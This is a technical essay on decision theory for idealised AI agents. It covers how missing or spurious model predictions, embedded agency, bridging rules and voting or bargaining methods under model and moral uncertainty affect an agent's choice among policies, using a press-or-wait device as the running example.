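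The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. If the utility function is non-negative, continuous and possible to approximate from below, the Choquet value of the best policy can also be approximated from below. The standard value with negative rewards generally cannot. But Wyeth and Hutter note that this advantage does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI, because those require only limit computability.

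### Valuing Model C's missing predictions

The device shows how these treatments affect an agent with more than one model. Suppose each run brings a single reward at the end, which is 10 for opening the valve, −10 for jamming it and 0 otherwise. The agent has a credence of 0.8 in Model A and 0.2 in Model C. The best policy that begins with a wait is worth 3.5 in both models, and the best one that begins with a press is worth 5 in Model A. (The credences, the 5 and Model C's 3.5 are invented.)

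Rescaling cannot supply a value in Model C alone, since there is no remaining probability to rescale. In the mixture, rescaling makes the value of the first press depend only on Model A. If the missing probability means termination, the press is worth 0 in Model C. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, the press is worth −10 there. The last two columns show the effect of adding 5 to every reward.

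| Treatment of Model C's silence | Press first | Wait first | Press first, rewards raised by 5 | Wait first, rewards raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 5 | 3.5 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Termination | 4 | 3.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

With the original rewards, an agent that expects termination presses first, while an agent that assumes the worst waits. Raising the rewards makes the agent that expects termination wait too, because the hidden 0 in Model C does not rise with them. The increase does not change the choice under the other two treatments.

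Whether the agent presses first also depends on its credence in Model C. With the original rewards, an agent that expects termination presses first if this credence is below 0.3, while an agent that assumes the worst does so only if it is below 0.1.

Model C's missing predictions are better read as ignorance, because nobody has recorded a run that began with a press and nothing in the records suggests that a press would end anything. If an engineer instead believed that a press would destroy the sensor, a model could include this as an explicit final percept with a suitable reward. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* warns that adding such a percept changes the formal environment, so the assumptions behind the theorems need to be rechecked. It also says that anyone extending AIXI must state how they treat missing probability. AIXI itself has no engineer's knowledge to draw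 on when a program stops producing output.

Bayes' rule can eliminate Model C even if the agent treats a missing prediction as ignorance. Suppose the agent uses the device many times and one day presses first. Model C gave a probability of 0 to whatever the sensor then shows, so its weight falls to 0 and stays there. The agent loses a good summary of what follows a wait, although none of the model's predictions was wrong. The agent could avoid this by not updating on steps where a model makes no prediction, but then a model that made predictions only at the easiest steps would never lose weight for skipping the others.

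## World models that contain the agent

Models that stop predicting still take the agent's action as an input, as do the corridors, the experts' POMDPs and the other programs in AIXI's mixture. A purely physical model has no such input. It describes a room containing a device and a robot, and the robot's movements follow from the laws of physics like everything else.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He acts only through the controller and sees only the screen, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is a fact about that world, and since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. The paper calls agents like Emmy *embedded*. They lack the well-defined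 input and output channels that the list of policies was built on.

### Attaching a policy to physical events

To evaluate a policy in a physical model, the agent needs a *bridging rule*, which specifies the physical events that count as its actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, give the example of a rule that translates a quantum wavefunction into the pixel values of a camera. (The bridge laws that Pärnpuu discusses are different, because they link the categories of two theories.)

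Two models may need different rules for attaching the same table to physical events. Suppose the agent with the press-or-wait device is unsure where its program runs. In Model D, the program runs on a chip inside the robot, and "press" is a voltage on the wire to the motor. In Model E, it runs on a server in another building, and "press" is a pattern of radio waves. "Wait, then press on light and wait on dark" is the same table in both models, but it attaches to the wire in Model D and to the radio waves in Model E.

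Copies make the rule harder to write, because if a backup chip runs the same program, someone has to decide whether its output is also the agent's action. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same code and the same experiences. You might think you control both or only one, depending on where you draw the boundary around yourself.

Bridging rules can also be long. AIXI halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit, so if two models are otherwise equally simple, the one with a bridging rule 20 bits shorter starts with about a million times the weight. Kosoy and Appel think the rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. They worry that an agent could become convinced it lives in a simulation, because the simulation's builders can make the agent's interface easy to describe.

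Kosoy and Appel also consider the retort that an agent like AIXI should learn the bridging rule fairly quickly, because it needs to make only a limited number of mistakes before it predicts as well as any rule of a given length. They answer that extra length can slow practical learners much more. For example, if an agent gets a reward only for entering the correct n-digit password, the time it needs to learn the password grows exponentially with n.

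With a rule in place, the physical model gives a probability to every history. Let P(x) be the model's probability for a complete course of physical events x. The probability of a history h is then

λ(h) = Σ P(x),

where the sum runs over every x from which the rule reads off a sequence that begins with h. To evaluate a policy, the agent also needs the probability of each observation o after each action a that the policy prescribes:

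λ(o | h, a) = λ(h, a, o) / λ(h, a).

### Actions with probability 0

Suppose Model D describes the robot's circuits in enough detail to predict its behaviour exactly. The robot will wait, then press if it sees light and wait if it sees dark. A press at the first step therefore has probability 0, and so does a press followed by light, so the formula for the probability of light after a press gives 0/0, which is undefined.

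If light and dark are both possible after the wait, seven of the eight policies require an action with probability 0 at some point, so Model D can be used to assess only the policy that the robot will follow anyway. Model C's gaps arose because nobody had recorded a press at the first step, and more data could have filled them, whereas Model D has gaps because it contains too much information about the agent.

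Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that knows its own source code should then be certain of its own action. Agents with limited reasoning ability may have the same problem, since they can sometimes work out what they will do.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities never divides by 0, but it can fail in another way. In the *five-and-ten problem*, which Demski and Garrabrant present in code, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program A, the world is a program U, and each can refer to the other's code.

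- U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.
- A searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

With enough time to search, A returns 5, though it looks as if A should return 10. Let S be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

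1. Suppose S has a proof. A finds it, and because 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. A does not return 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. A's proof system can establish this by going through steps 1 to 3.
5. *Löb's theorem* states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. So S has a proof.
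6. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is logically correct. The agent does not take the $10, so any claim about what follows if it does is vacuously true, including the claim that it gets nothing. The mistake is using such a claim, which Demski and Garrabrant call a *spurious counterfactual*, to make a choice. Giving the agent more time makes the problem worse, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

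The program above is biased because it takes the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches for any proof about the results of both actions, starting with the shortest, and takes the bill with the higher payoff according to that proof. In this simple world, it finds the correct proof first and takes the $10. But if someone rewrites U as a complicated program with the same outputs, the correct proof becomes longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

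A spurious value harms a shared option space more than a missing one. An agent can notice that a policy is undefined and decide how to handle it, but here both options have values and one is wrong.

### Uncertainty about one's own action

An agent can avoid 0/0 by giving every action at least a small probability, but the resulting values may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right looks bad however good the right path is, because an agent that goes right is probably malfunctioning, which would have other bad consequences. The agent may keep going left for this reason alone.

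The agent could also force itself to take a random action now and then, at moments it cannot predict. Over many similar choices, it would learn what each action leads to, but only when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer could not have foreseen a single random theft and may not punish it, but would see a policy of stealing in the code and might reject the applicant. An agent that chooses among policies needs to know the value of each policy, and the outcome of a random theft is misleading evidence about the value of a policy of stealing.

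### Intervening on a marked action

Another answer is to mark one variable in the model as the agent's action and set it from outside. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work with models in which a hidden state s influences both the action a and the percept e that follows:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

*Evidential decision theory* treats the action as evidence about the hidden state and predicts the percept with

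P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a).

*Causal decision theory* intervenes. It deletes the factor P(a | s), which says how the hidden state influences the action, and uses

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s).

Both sums run over the hidden states. Suppose the robot's room is hot or cool with equal probability, and heat affects the robot's circuits so that it presses with probability 0.8 in a hot room and 0.2 in a cool one. A press is worth 6 if the room is cool and −4 if it is hot, and a wait is worth 0. (The figures are invented.)

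| Method | Probability of a hot room, given a press | Value of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2 |
| Intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 |

Pressing does not heat the room, so intervention gives the more sensible answer here. It does worse in *Newcomb's problem*, where a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box and leave a visible $1,000. An agent that intervenes takes both and usually finds the closed box empty. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility an agent gets by following it, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

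Intervention removes the model's prediction of the agent's action from the calculation, so giving an action a low probability does no harm. But the agent still needs P(e | s, a) for every action, including those it never takes. A causal model can list these probabilities separately, whereas Model D contains only what will actually happen. Everitt and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability in every hidden state, but their agents follow deterministic policies, so their models are always slightly wrong about the agent.

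The modeller also has to decide what belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show how to rewrite any of their models with a single hidden state, without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and percepts. Rewriting the example this way makes the temperature part of the chance that determines what follows a press, and intervention then gives −2 instead of 1. Two experts could therefore agree on the probability of everything the robot does and observes but still value the same press differently. How to make this choice in general is an open question.

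If the causal structure is settled, policies remain usable as options. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone. The two predictions can differ if the agent treats its choices as evidence. In one of their examples, a parasite makes people more likely to pet kittens. An agent that might meet a kitten later can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence concludes that it probably has no parasite, because it would not pet a kitten, and skips the doctor, while an agent that treats only its next action as evidence sees the doctor.

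Using whole policies as evidence also brings back 0/0 over long periods. If a model gives each of a policy's actions a probability of 0.9, the probability of a hundred such actions in a row is about 0.00003, and over an infinite lifetime it is 0.

Everitt and colleagues concede that even these theories are not fully physical. If an agent plays against a copy of its own source code, the copy defects exactly when the agent does, but their models leave out this link because it is logical, not causal. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) instead treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. A different decision would mean a different output wherever that function is computed, so the agent needs to know where in the world this happens.

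### An agent that predicts itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, starts from joint distributions over actions and percepts, like λ above. It calls each such distribution a *universe*. A universe has one part that predicts the agent's next action and another that predicts the next percept given that action. The agent has a weighted mixture ρ of universes. To evaluate a policy π, it removes the mixture's predictions of its own actions and puts π in their place:

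ρ^π(history) = Π π(aₜ | earlier history) · ρ(eₜ | earlier history, aₜ),

where the product runs over the steps t. This works for any policy, so the whole list survives.

AIXI changes its models' weights only when it receives a percept. This agent also changes them when it acts, because each universe assigns a probability to the action too. Suppose two robots with similar programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. The agent gives equal weight to two universes. The robots choose independently within each universe, each cooperating with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

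If the agent cooperates, the weight of the cooperative universe rises to 0.9. The chance that the other robot cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so cooperating is worth 2.46. Defecting lowers that chance to 0.18 and is worth 1.54, so the agent cooperates. An agent that did not treat its own action as evidence would put the chance at 0.5 either way. It would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 2.5, so it would defect. The two agents choose from the same list of options but assign them different values.

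To avoid 0/0, the paper requires a *grain of uncertainty*: the mixture must give every history and every next action a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything is random satisfies this requirement. Every policy then has a value, but the random universe may determine that value.

Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten choice repeatedly, and its interface allows payments of $0, $1, $5 and $10. It gives a weight of 0.99 to a universe in which it always takes the $5 bill and receives $5, and 0.01 to a universe in which its choices and payments are random. If it takes the $10 bill, only the random universe remains possible, where the average payment is $4. If it takes the $5 bill, it expects just under $5. So it takes the $5 bill, the prediction comes true, and the weight of the first universe rises.

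The paper proves that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if the mixture gives some weight to the actual universe, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. The example meets this condition because the agent does always take the $5. It predicts its own future almost perfectly and never finds out what it would have gotten by taking the $10 bill.

A grain of truth is also hard to arrange in general. The actual universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its mixture. Adding that universe to the mixture can change what the agent does, and therefore which universe is actual. The paper avoids this circularity by using idealised predictors that can answer questions about programs that use the same predictors.

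This approach does not supply the bridging rule. It defines a universe as a distribution over fixed sets of actions and percepts, so someone must already have decided whether "press" is a voltage or a radio signal.

### Asking which programs the world runs

Kosoy and Appel try to avoid bridging rules by treating the agent as a program and looking for where the physical world runs it.

Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, so one may contain atoms and another may contain fields. All the hypotheses refer to the same finite list of programs. A *computational universe* is a table with an output for every program on the list. The agent is unsure which table is correct, because it cannot work out all the outputs in advance. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the table and the physical state.

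The list includes the agent's own program, with a separate entry for each history it might receive. Together these entries form a policy, because they specify what the agent does after every history. Policies are therefore available in every hypothesis, even if no two hypotheses share a physical state.

The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation for working out which programs a physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical facts depend on the program's output. Suppose a program can output "press" or "wait", and the valve ends up open with probability 0.9 after "press" and 0.2 after "wait". The output changes the probability of an open valve by 0.7, so the world runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the output made no difference to anything physical, the world might not run the program. The transform can't rule out that a program is running, because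 a closer look at the world could always reveal traces of it.

To evaluate a policy, the agent considers only the cases in which its program acts as the policy prescribes, and calculates the highest expected loss among them. The program has to match the policy only after real histories, which the agent reaches through steps at which the world actually ran its program. It therefore does not have to match the policy in a copy of the agent with false memories.

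In the five-and-ten problem, a suitable hypothesis leaves the program's output completely open. The agent gets $10 if the output is 10 and $5 if it is 5, so it takes the $10. This requires the kind of ignorance that Wyeth and Hutter represent with a set of probability distributions. If a hypothesis fixed the output at 5, no cases with output 10 would remain. The expected loss of taking the $10 would then be 0 rather than undefined, and 0 is the best possible score when losses cannot be negative. The same would be true of any action that the agent is certain not to take. Kosoy and Appel call this result "Nirvana", and with ordinary probability distributions most policies would lead to it.

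The approach also requires that the list contain the agent's source code and that the agent have access to a computer whose results it can trust. Kosoy and Appel fix the sets of actions and observations and the number of steps. They move the interface from the physical world to the program, where actions are outputs and observations are inputs. They prove that, for an ordinary environment with a clear boundary, a policy has the same expected loss as under the usual calculation if the environment's predictions about the computer are consistent with the policy.

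The approach also limits the preferences an agent can have. Running more programs in the world must never increase the agent's loss. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem to have preferences that break this rule, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. They also regard their definition of a real history as tentative, and have not yet proved how well such an agent would learn.

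### When the interface changes

De Blanc left the problem of replaced motors and sensors to others, and none of these methods deals with it directly. Suppose an engineer gives the press-or-wait device a new sensor that can also report a flicker. The eight old policies don't specify a response to a flicker. If she treats a flicker as dark, each old policy becomes one of the 16 new ones. The other eight new policies respond differently to a flicker and to dark, so they have no old counterpart. If she treats a flicker as light instead, the old policies become a partly different set of eight.

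An agent that expects the new sensor can include all three readings from the start. Models of the old sensor assign probability 0 to a flicker, so the extra instruction does not affect a policy's value in those models. But this only works if someone foresees the new reading. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same difficulty for *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. A realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self may not know enough to make all the decisions.

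A different time step changes much more. Suppose one model has a step every second, another every half second, and the run lasts two seconds. With two actions and two observations, the slow model has 8 policies and the fast one has 2¹⁵ = 32,768. To use a slow policy in the fast model, someone must decide whether a one-second press means two short presses or a short press and a wait, and which of the two sensor readings in each second the policy responds to. These decisions form a bridging rule between the two interfaces, and different rules can give the same slow policy different values.

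If the agent used the half-second step for both models, most of the 32,768 policies would be undefined in the slow model, because it doesn't predict what happens within a second.

Kosoy and Appel make it easier to carry a goal across such changes by defining losses in terms of the programs that the world runs, without reference to actions or observations. A person's loss function could therefore apply to a machine with different motors and sensors, although the machine would still need its own list of policies.

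### What the designer knows

The strongest defense of a fixed interface is that the designer already has the bridging rule. She connected the motor to the chip and wrote the line of code that sends "press". She may be unsure whether atoms or fields are fundamental, or whether the valve will jam, but she knows which wire carries the command. Any physical model she takes seriously has to contain that wire in some form. If she is choosing a policy to install in the robot, she is in Alexei's position and can treat the world as a function of her choice.

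This also solves the five-and-ten problem for her. She can work out what a robot would get if she programmed it to take the $10, without asking what would happen if the existing robot did something it is certain not to do. Demski and Garrabrant accept that such problems look easy from outside. In their view, anyone who can imagine putting different agents into a situation has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is "most of the work".

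They argue that an agent inside the world cannot solve the problem the same way, because it cannot observe how the world depends on its choice. The designer could build her bridging rule into the agent, which would then plan as if it stood outside the world. The rule would stop being correct if someone copied the program or moved it to other hardware. Designers can also overlook a channel, as when a genetic algorithm (a search method modelled on evolution) repurposed a computer's motherboard as a radio.

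A policy records only behaviour, so it may also leave out something that matters in a physical model. Two programs with the same policy can use different amounts of power, and an interviewer who reads source code might hire one and reject the other. The policy then has no single value in the model, but the designer can give it one by deciding in advance which program will carry out each policy.

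## Voting and bargaining over raw policies

Even if every model assigns a value to every policy, the agent may be unable to combine the values because they are in different units. It could instead hold a vote on the policies, in which each model's share of the votes equals the agent's credence in that model. Or it could choose the policy that negotiators would agree on if each represented one model.

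Philosophers developed voting and bargaining methods for *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics have no obvious common unit, but each can rank a set of options, and a simple vote needs only those rankings. World models can rank options too, but the set of options is a problem because an interface generates every possible table of actions, and many of those tables may lead to the same outcome in a given model.

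### The Borda rule

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend the *Borda rule* for theories that only rank their options. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it and half a point for every option tied with it. The chooser multiplies each theory's points by her credence in that theory, then adds up each option's results across theories.

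In one of their examples, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has a credence of 0.35 in a theory that ranks a conviction first, a retrial second and an acquittal last. She has a credence of 0.34 in a theory that ranks them retrial, acquittal, conviction, and 0.31 in one that ranks them acquittal, retrial, conviction. The retrial gets 0.35 + 0.68 + 0.31 = 1.34 points, the acquittal 0.96 and the conviction 0.70. The retrial wins because no theory ranks it last, even though the theory she finds most likely ranks a conviction first.

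MacAskill and colleagues prefer this rule to methods based on head-to-head majorities because, under those methods, a chooser who becomes more confident in a theory can end up with an option that the theory ranks lower.

If the theories also specify how much better one option is than another, the Borda rule ignores that information. In that case, MacAskill and colleagues recommend *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's values to have the same variance across the options, then sums them, weighted by credence in each theory.

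### Eight policies or five groups

Model C specifies nothing after a first press. Suppose the agent with the press-or-wait device treats this as the end of the interaction. The four policies that begin with a press are then duplicates in Model C because their second action never matters, so its eight policies form only five groups. In Model A, all eight lead to different outcomes.

The table gives each policy's value in both models and the resulting Borda points. The two models' units are not comparable. The values for Model C and three of Model A's values for a first press are newly invented.

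| First step | After light | After dark | Value in A | Points from A | Value in C | Points from C, 8 policies | Points from C, 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | press | wait | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| press | press | press | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| press | wait | wait | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| press | wait | press | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| wait | press | wait | 3.5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
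| wait | press | press | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| wait | wait | wait | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| wait | wait | press | −3.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the count over 8 policies, each press-first policy ties with three others and gets 1.5 points. The worst wait-first policy gets 4, so the gap is 2.5. In the count over 5 groups the gap is only 1, although Model C's predictions are the same.

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.75 in Model A and 0.25 in Model C. On the full ballot, "press, then press on light and wait on dark" gets 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 5.625 points. The policy with the next-highest score, "wait, then press on light and wait on dark", gets 5.5, so the agent presses first.

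Deleting three of the four duplicates before the vote can change which policy wins. They are duplicates only in Model C, where the agent has no reason to keep one rather than another, but in Model A their values range from 1 to 5. If the agent keeps the one worth 5, the ballot has five policies, and the press-first policy gets 3 points to its rival's 3.25, so the agent waits. If it keeps the one worth 1, it has deleted the policy that won the full vote.

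### A measure over the options

MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same weakness in a trolley problem. A runaway train will kill five people unless Sophie flips a switch, which kills one person on another track, or pushes a large man in front of the train. Given her credences in three moral theories, flipping the switch gets 1.25 points, doing nothing gets 1.2 and pushing the man gets 0.55. If the switch can go left or right with the same effect, doing nothing gets 1.8 points and each way of flipping the switch gets 1.75. By these scores, Sophie should now do nothing instead of flipping the switch, only because flipping it counts as two options.

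Their remedy is a *measure*, which gives each option a size so that all the sizes add up to 1. An option's score under a theory is then the total size of the options the theory ranks below it minus the total size of those it ranks above it. If doing nothing, flipping the switch and pushing the man each have size 1/3, flipping the switch beats doing nothing by 0.167 to 0.133. The result is the same if Sophie counts the two directions of the switch as separate options, because they share the 1/3 assigned to flipping it.

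The remedy works here because the direction of the switch is irrelevant under all the theories. Model A and Model C differ on which policies are duplicates, so they lead to different measures. In Model A, every policy is distinct and might have size 1/8. In Model C, each of the five groups might have size 1/5, which leaves 1/20 for each press-first policy. The agent could also use a separate measure for each model's scores.

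| Measure | Score of the best press-first policy | Score of the best wait-first policy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes for all 8 policies | 0.531 | 0.500 | press first |
| Equal sizes for Model C's 5 groups | 0.513 | 0.650 | wait first |
| Each model's own measure | 0.456 | 0.481 | wait first |

The two measures differ more in longer interactions. With three steps, 64 of the 128 policies begin with a press. Model C puts all 64 in one group, and if it distinguishes all the others, it has 65 groups. Together, those 64 policies have size 1/2 if all policies have equal size, and 1/65 if all groups do.

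Some duplicates do no harm. Suppose Model B treats a press on a locked button as a wait. Policies that differ only after dark are then duplicates, so the eight policies form four pairs. Because every group has two members, giving all policies equal size produces the same measure as giving all groups equal size.

Giving all policies equal size requires only the interface, but it isn't neutral, because the combined size of a group of policies depends on how finely the designer divided the actions. If she replaces "press" with "press hard" and "press softly", there are 3³ = 27 policies, and 18 of them begin with a press. Their combined size rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even if hard and soft presses are identical in every model.

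Tarsney (2019) doubts that any natural measure would keep the Borda rule from depending on irrelevant empirical facts in an implausible way. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also criticises the rule's sensitivity to near-copies and to options that are worse for everyone. He proposes calculating the options' weights from the voters' preferences. For an agent with several models, the weights would come from all the models' rankings together, so nobody would have to choose one model's grouping.

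Variance voting also needs a measure, but in this example the choice of measure affects it less than it affects the Borda rule. Under the Borda rule, the agent waits first if its credence in Model C is above 0.267 when all policies have equal size, or above 0.179 when all groups have equal size. Under variance voting, the thresholds are 0.178 and 0.169. The duplicate policies change the variance of Model C's values only slightly, whereas the Borda rule counts every policy that an option beats, including duplicates.

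### Bargaining over achievable values

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and apply a solution that goes back to John Nash. For the device, the agent would choose the policy π, or the random mixture of policies, that maximises

(U_A(π) − d_A)^0.75 × (U_C(π) − d_C)^0.25.

U_A and U_C are the policy's values in the two models, and the exponents are the agent's credences. d_A and d_C form the *disagreement point*, which in an ordinary negotiation is what the parties get if they fail to agree. The agent considers only policies that are at least as good as this point in both models. Changing the unit or the zero point of one model's values does not affect the choice, so the two sets of values don't need a common scale.

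Duplicate policies don't affect the bargaining solution if the disagreement point stays fixed. Each policy enters the formula only as a pair of values, so listing the same pair again changes nothing. The four policies that are duplicates under Model C have the pairs (5, 0), (4, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), with Model A's value first. These pairs remain separate, and the agent doesn't have to decide whether to merge them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that copies of a theory are harmless as well. If the agent lists Model C twice and splits its credence in Model C between the copies, their two factors multiply to give the original factor.

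However, the negotiation is hypothetical and can't actually break down, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest, among other candidates, the lowest value that each theory gives to any available option. They also consider restricting this to Pareto-optimal options. In the device, these are the best press-first policy, the best wait-first policy and mixtures of the two.

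| Disagreement point | Value in A | Value in C | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest values among all 8 policies | −3.5 | 0 | the best wait-first policy |
| The same, after deleting "wait, then wait on light and press on dark" | 0 | 0 | the best press-first policy with probability 1/6, otherwise the best wait-first one |
| Lowest values among Pareto optimal policies | 3.5 | 0 | the best press-first policy with probability 3/4, otherwise the best wait-first one |

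The deleted policy is worse in both models than "wait, then press on light and wait on dark", so no negotiator would propose it. Deleting it still changes the solution, because it had the lowest value in Model A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it compelling that such options should make no difference, and they count this as a reason to use only Pareto optimal options when setting the disagreement point. They add that variance voting could avoid the same problem by calculating variance over only those options.

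Another candidate for the disagreement point is the result of drawing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and doing what that theory ranks highest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this is undefined if one theory has several options tied for first place and another theory distinguishes between them. Duplicates are therefore a problem again. If Model C ranked its four duplicates first, its choice could be worth anything from 1 to 5 in Model A. Drawing one of the four with equal chances would make the disagreement point well defined, but it would mean counting policies again.

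The solution also depends on which decisions the agent bargains over together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a budget either to reducing human extinction risk or to homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, while common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless. If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and with the example's figures her expected value is 0 under both theories. If she bargains over both decisions together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both theories.

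Using whole policies reduces this dependence because a policy covers every decision in the interaction, but it doesn't remove it, since someone still decides where the interaction begins and ends. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising expected value after a rescaling like the one in variance voting. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

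### Voting one action at a time

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built learning agents that vote on each action instead of on whole policies. They tested the agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with a utilitarian theory that counts everyone harmed and a deontological theory that counts mainly the harm the agent causes. The number of people on the main track varied from 1 to 10.

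One of their methods is *Nash voting*, which is different from the bargaining solution above. Each theory has its own neural network, and each network gets the same budget of votes for a whole run. At every step the networks cast votes for or against the possible actions. The agent weights the votes by its credences and takes the action with the highest total. The networks train against each other, and each learns to get the best result for its own theory.

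The other method is a version of variance voting. For each theory, the agent estimates the value of every action, given how it will actually behave afterwards. It subtracts the theory's average value across the actions and divides by a measure of how much the theory's values typically vary. It then adds up each action's results across theories, weighted by its credence in each theory.

In the ordinary trolley problem, the stakes did not affect the outcome of Nash voting. The theory with the higher credence won whether X was 2 or 10, because both networks used all their votes on a single choice. When a run had two trolley problems, the networks saved some votes for the later one, and the stakes began to affect the outcome. Under variance voting, the agent flipped the switch more readily as X rose.

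A second grid world offered a compromise. Pushing a large man is worth −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology, diverting the train towards two people is worth −2 and −1, and doing nothing is worth −X and 0. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never diverted the train under Nash voting, but it did under variance voting when its credences in the two theories were fairly close.

Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology, while Nash voting was unaffected. Under variance voting, the agent never took the action, but in many situations its presence made the agent do nothing instead of flipping the switch. The extra action greatly increases the variance of utilitarian values, so rescaling shrinks the utilitarian difference between the other two actions. In a simplified calculation with one decision and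 five people on the track, the agent flips the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism is at least about 0.57 without the doomsday action, and about 0.89 with it.

Deleting the doomsday action before the vote would help in this case, because both theories rank it last. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the agent would have to restore the action if it had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favours doomsday.

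Duplicates occur in these grid worlds too. The agent always has four moves to choose from, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. In a corner, two of the four moves therefore have the same effect, but the variance formula gives each of them full weight. Ecoffet and Lehman did not test how much this matters.

The experiments illustrate how the methods behave but don't measure how often they fail. Each result comes from one training run, and Ecoffet and Lehman chose the theories' values themselves. The agent's choices also kept changing during some of the training, mostly under Nash voting. In those cases, Ecoffet and Lehman picked the plot that seemed closest to a stable result.

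### One vote for the whole run

Voting separately at each step can go wrong, as another of the grid worlds shows. A guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Under utilitarianism the lie itself doesn't matter, while under deontology lying is wrong and pushing is even worse. With an ordinary learning method, the agent often lied and then did not push, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. The method had estimated the utilitarian value of lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. Estimating values from the agent's actual behaviour largely fixed this.

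A single vote over whole policies avoids the mistake without a special learning method, because "lie, then don't push" is one option on the ballot. If utilitarianism ties it with doing nothing and deontology ranks it lower, it gets fewer Borda points in total than doing nothing and cannot win.

Voting once also removes a circularity. The variance in Ecoffet and Lehman's method depends on which situations the agent encounters, which in turn depend on the outcome of the vote. They give an example in which the agent switches between two policies forever. This can't happen with a ballot of complete policies, because the value of a complete policy in a given model doesn't depend on any vote.

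Ecoffet and Lehman consider a single vote over policies for a different reason, to make random voting safer. Suppose the agent follows a randomly drawn theory at each step, and the best action under a theory with a credence of 0.001 is to press a doomsday button. After 1,000 steps, the agent has about a 63% chance of having pressed it. Drawing only once, at the start, keeps the chance at 0.1%. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice, because many teams would deploy agents, each with its own draw, and every change in a designer's credences would require a new draw.

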